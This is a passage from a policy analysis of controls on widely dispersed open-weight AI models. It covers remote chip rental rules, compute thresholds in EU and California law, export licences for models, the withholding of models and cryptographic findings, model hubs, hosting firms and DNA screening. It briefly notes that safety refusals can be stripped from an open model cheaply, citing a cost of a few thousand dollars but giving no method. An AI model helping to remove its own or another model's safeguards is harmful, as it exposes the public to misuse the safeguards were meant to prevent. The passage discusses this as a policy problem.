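Developers who cannot buy chips can rent them. According to Congressman Michael Lawler, American controls on physical exports did not cover remote access before November 2026, so a Chinese company could rent restricted chips in another country. If Moonshot only rented chips in Thailand, it may have used this gap. Buying the servers would have required a licence.

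On 16 November, BIS issued a rule to close the gap. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that overseas data centres serving companies from countries such as China, Russia and Iran must now identify their end users. It also describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

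The American interim rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary. A data centre needs a licence if it uses controlled chips to provide "significant" computing power to a company that is based, or has its ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, except for qualifying customers with headquarters in the United States. Local universities and start-ups in those five countries therefore have to wait for their suppliers to get a licence, while qualifying American competitors operating there do not.

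This rule could slow the large Chinese developers, who supply most of the strongest open models. It does little to stop a criminal in Europe from renting eight chips to remove a model's refusals. To reach smaller customers, governments would have to make cloud companies check everyone who rents a meaningful amount of computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such checks as achievable soon, since each company could easily carry them out. But a customer can split a job between several companies or countries, and nobody yet adds up one customer's use across all of them.

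Cloud companies can also look for training runs without reading a customer's data. Software that examined power use, network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative conditions. That sounds impressive, but most flagged jobs could still be innocent. Suppose a computing centre runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds. The share of flagged jobs that really are AI training is:

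$$\frac{0.95 \times 100}{0.95 \times 100 + 0.05 \times 9{,}900} = \frac{95}{590} \approx 16\%$$

The other 495 flagged jobs might be climate simulations or drug research, and someone would have to question those customers. The software also becomes less accurate when training is spread across several companies, and nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to fool it.

Electricity use reveals only the larger sites. Training BLOOM drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, while the chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B drew more than 11 megawatts. A participant in the Covenant-72B run needed only eight chips, which together draw about as much power as a home charger for an electric car, too little for a grid operator to pick out.

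### Legal duties at release

A single organisation can keep a model from everyone else only until it publishes the weights. European and American laws impose duties at the point of this decision, mostly on developers above a compute threshold.

The EU AI Act exempts open-source developers from some of its duties. A developer qualifies if it publishes the model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. It does not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must keep for regulators and for companies that build on their models. It must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

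The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of the largest open models therefore have to evaluate and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, just as developers of closed models do. Protection against theft does little once anyone can download the weights. The Act also covers foreign developers that place a model on the European market.

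People who modify a model get much less attention. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who changes a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation:

$$C_{\text{change}} > \frac{1}{3} \, C_{\text{original}}$$

If the modifier cannot find out how much computation the original model's training took, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 FLOP. Even above that threshold, the modifier's duties cover only the change.

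California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, whether or not they publish the weights. They must release a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who report dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but the law does not let the state stop a release.

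### Why thresholds miss adapted models

Fine-tuning s1 took about 10^19 FLOP, or one ten-millionth of California's threshold, if each chip ran at the speed Meta measured. The Stanford team would have needed more than 100,000 times as much to reach a third of the computation used to train its Alibaba base model. California counts later fine-tuning towards a model's total, but the statute is unclear on whether a small company that fine-tunes another developer's model must also count the computation used to train the original.

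Removing safeguards also takes far too little compute to trigger these laws. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model at a few thousand dollars. At $2 per chip-hour, $3,000 buys 1,500 hours, enough for about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. A third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold is about 1,500 times that amount.

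If legislators lowered the threshold for modifications enough to cover a $3,000 job, it would also cover a large share of the world's university laboratories and AI start-ups. A more practical approach is to require the original developer to test what others could do with the model after modifying it cheaply, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and to base the release decision on the result. There are few such developers, and they understand their models best.

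Regulators would also need to check what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to verify a developer's compute figures. This weakness matters more for a company that regulators have never heard of than for a well-known one, which risks a scandal if it lies.

### Licences for model weights

American export law has mostly not restricted published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that in January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of some advanced closed models but excluded models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

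The Commerce Department then went much further with two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It required a licence before any foreign national could use them, which made Anthropic switch them off in June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement of this kind unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers.

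Khawam argues in Lawfare that export controls can still help after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The June order illustrates a hosted model's strengths and weaknesses as a chokepoint. Anthropic could shut off access within hours because every request passed through its service. It could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it had to cut off Americans as well. An order could not have shut off access to weights that were already public.

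Requiring a licence before publishing weights might work in principle for American developers. However, an article in Just Security argues that they would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access in the usual sense, and that the requirement would do little about misuse inside the United States. American courts might also reject it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as protected speech, and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections either way.

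### Withholding models and discoveries

Developers can hold back dangerous abilities without a law requiring it. In September 2026 OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level in cybersecurity, and that it would at first limit the model's most powerful abilities in that area to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Because the restriction applies to a service, OpenAI can extend or withdraw access as it learns more.

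Developers can also withhold what a model has discovered. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers.

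In July, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which detailed an attack on a proposed digital signature scheme called HAWK and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. It is sensible to publish flaws that don't yet endanger anyone and withhold those that do, much as security researchers already do with software flaws.

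The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a few AI laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports careful disclosure when defenders need time, but opposes slowing the research, because adversaries could make the same discoveries anyway. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but her argument does not depend on that interest. Two companies had just found weaknesses independently, which suggests that others can too.

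Anthropic and OpenAI largely agree. In their statement, they quote Goldwasser's article and concede that "American labs are not the only research labs". They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, and to finish the critical systems first.

Secrecy is useful here because a replacement already exists and defenders only need time to install it. If a rival takes $T_r$ months to find the same weakness and an organisation takes $T_m$ months to replace its encryption, the organisation is exposed for:

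$$\max(0,\; T_m - T_r) \text{ months}$$

If a rival needs five months to exploit the weaknesses, an organisation that replaces its vulnerable encryption in seven months is exposed for two months, while one that takes three years is exposed for 31. Even the faster organisation cannot protect messages that an adversary recorded before the replacement and decrypts later. Keeping the weaknesses secret also hampers defenders, because outside experts cannot judge how serious they are or which systems to replace first.

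Dispersal shortens $T_r$, because more groups can run models good enough to repeat a discovery. It may also make companies less willing to hold back a model, because customers can switch to an open one a few months later. Withholding a model can therefore gain a few months, but this helps only if people use the time.

### Model hubs and hosting firms

A model hub can inspect uploads, delete a model or require people to identify themselves before downloading it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let people report illegal content, but a model that could help with an attack is not necessarily illegal. Commercial pressure can work faster than law. In May 2025 Civitai, a hub for image models, banned models made to depict real people after payment companies pressured it.

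Such a ban makes harmful models harder to find, which probably deters casual users. A determined user can go to another hub or a file-sharing network, which is how the original LLaMA spread. Hub bans are therefore useful against models designed for abuse, but weak against a general model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Companies that run models for others are a stronger control point because every request passes through their service. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on models but says the companies that provide access to them are often best placed to act against misuse. Few people own the 18 H100s needed to hold Kimi K3 in memory, so most of its users outside large companies will probably rent access to it. People can avoid this control by running smaller models on their own machines.

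### The American debate over Chinese models

The US government cannot order a company in Beijing to keep its weights private, so it has considered measures aimed at Americans who use or host them. According to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, officials have since 2025 considered putting Chinese developers on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings, or using an executive order to impose security requirements and legal liability on American companies that host Chinese models. The Commerce Department had drafted rules by the summer of 2025.

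In July 2026, Kimi K3 revived the idea of banning Chinese AI models. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) reported that downloadable weights could make an outright ban almost impossible to enforce. The White House's AI framework, which relies on voluntary cooperation from developers, then left open models out. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3 (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

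Supporters of restrictions fear dependence as much as misuse. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, because Chinese companies can give away the weights and sell the products and services around them. The House Homeland Security Committee makes the same comparison. A congressional committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying its cheap equipment, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The Homeland Security Committee thinks models could be worse, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

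The committee also argues that open Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. It cites an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release as too dangerous five months earlier. The finding is stronger evidence that dangerous abilities have become public than that the gap has closed, because a five-month lag is within the range of four to seven months that other tests had already found.

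Krikorian and other opponents of a ban reply that criminals would ignore it. In *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, Schiffer (2026) argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI, and that curbs on American open models would push users towards Chinese ones.

Others reject a ban but still want rules. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees with the industry campaign that banning open models is a terrible idea, but argues that they should not therefore be exempt from duties to reduce risk. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, wants mandatory safety testing for every model, wherever it comes from. Mandatory testing is the most defensible position for hosted models, since the government could forbid American companies to host a model that failed, though this would not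 stop anyone from downloading the model from abroad.

By mid-October, the US government had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that it had neither issued a comprehensive policy on distillation nor used distillation as grounds for adding developers to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. Washington relied on narrower measures such as bans on government purchases, while American companies strengthened their technical defences. Z.ai was already on the Entity List for other reasons, but it still published GLM-5.3, and Americans could still download the model.

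In November the administration was considering a milder step. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a plan to make American companies disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Officials hoped to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, but it was unclear whether the plan had much support. The House committee's recommendations that month included building an American alternative, finding out which models companies run and penalising illicit distillation.

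Disclosure would help a company's customers and make it easier to warn people about a flaw in a widely used model, but it would have no effect on an attacker. It also depends on companies knowing which model they are running, and they may not know if a supplier has renamed it.

### Users

A developer or hosting company can ask users to prove who they are, give riskier abilities only to vetted customers, and ban people who misuse the service. These measures work on hosted models, open or closed. Legitimate users give up some privacy and time, and people without the right documents or employer can be excluded. An attacker can evade the measures by lying, stealing an identity or switching to a private copy of a model.

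Someone who runs a model on their own machine leaves no record with a provider, so governments have to rely on ordinary criminal law and investigation. These still work against people who commit crimes in countries with capable police, though usually only after the harm is done, and they reach few people who work under a hostile government's protection.

The House Homeland Security Committee describes a case in South Korea in which someone broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October 2026. Public reports say the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China with a DeepSeek model. If the attacker used DeepSeek's own service, the company could have closed the account, but if they ran a downloaded copy, only the banks' defences could have stopped them.

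### Synthetic DNA and other physical steps

A person planning a biological attack may need to order DNA, whichever AI model they use. A supplier that screens orders compares each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks the customer when it finds a match. Wider access to AI does not remove this control, which makes it one of the most useful when development is dispersed.

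Screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA has poor coverage. A 2024 US framework told institutions with federal research funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it did not bind private buyers. A presidential order in May 2025 called for a revised version. Britain's guidance is voluntary, and the European Commission proposed mandatory rules in December 2025.

Tests have also found gaps in the screening. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2025 a team led from Microsoft reported in *Science* that screening software missed many toxins that AI had redesigned. After the developers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The fix is encouraging because suppliers can update screening software centrally, whereas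 nobody can update every copy of a model.

For most customers, screening of DNA orders means little more than an identity check and an occasional delay, though researchers who study dangerous pathogens face more questions. Screening cannot stop someone who already has the material, and small laboratory machines that make DNA could let buyers avoid suppliers unless the machines also screen what they make.

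### What each control reaches and what it costs

| Control | What it still reaches | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and equipment export controls | Large developers in restricted countries, imperfectly | Licences, delays and lost sales, including in third countries |
| Chip registration and location checks | Resale and smuggling of new chips, but not remote renting | Paperwork, some loss of privacy, false alarms |
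| Cloud customer checks | People who rent many chips from companies that comply | Identity checks and questions about innocent jobs |
| Legal duties above a compute threshold | Developers of the largest models, but almost nobody who adapts them | Testing and reporting, mostly for large companies |
| Withholding weights | Abilities that no open model yet matches | Less research, privacy and independence from the developer |
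| Withholding discoveries | Rivals who have not yet found the same thing | Outsiders cannot check the danger or plan well |
| Removal from model hubs | Casual users and models designed for abuse | Wrongly removed models, harder research |
| Duties on hosting firms | Users of models too large to run at home | Filters that block real work, higher prices |
| Account checks and bans | Users of hosted models | Less privacy, exclusion of people who are hard to vet |
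| A national ban on foreign open models | Law-abiding companies in that country | Loss of cheap models that they can run privately |
| DNA-order screening | Anyone who must buy DNA from a supplier that screens | Identity checks and occasional delays |
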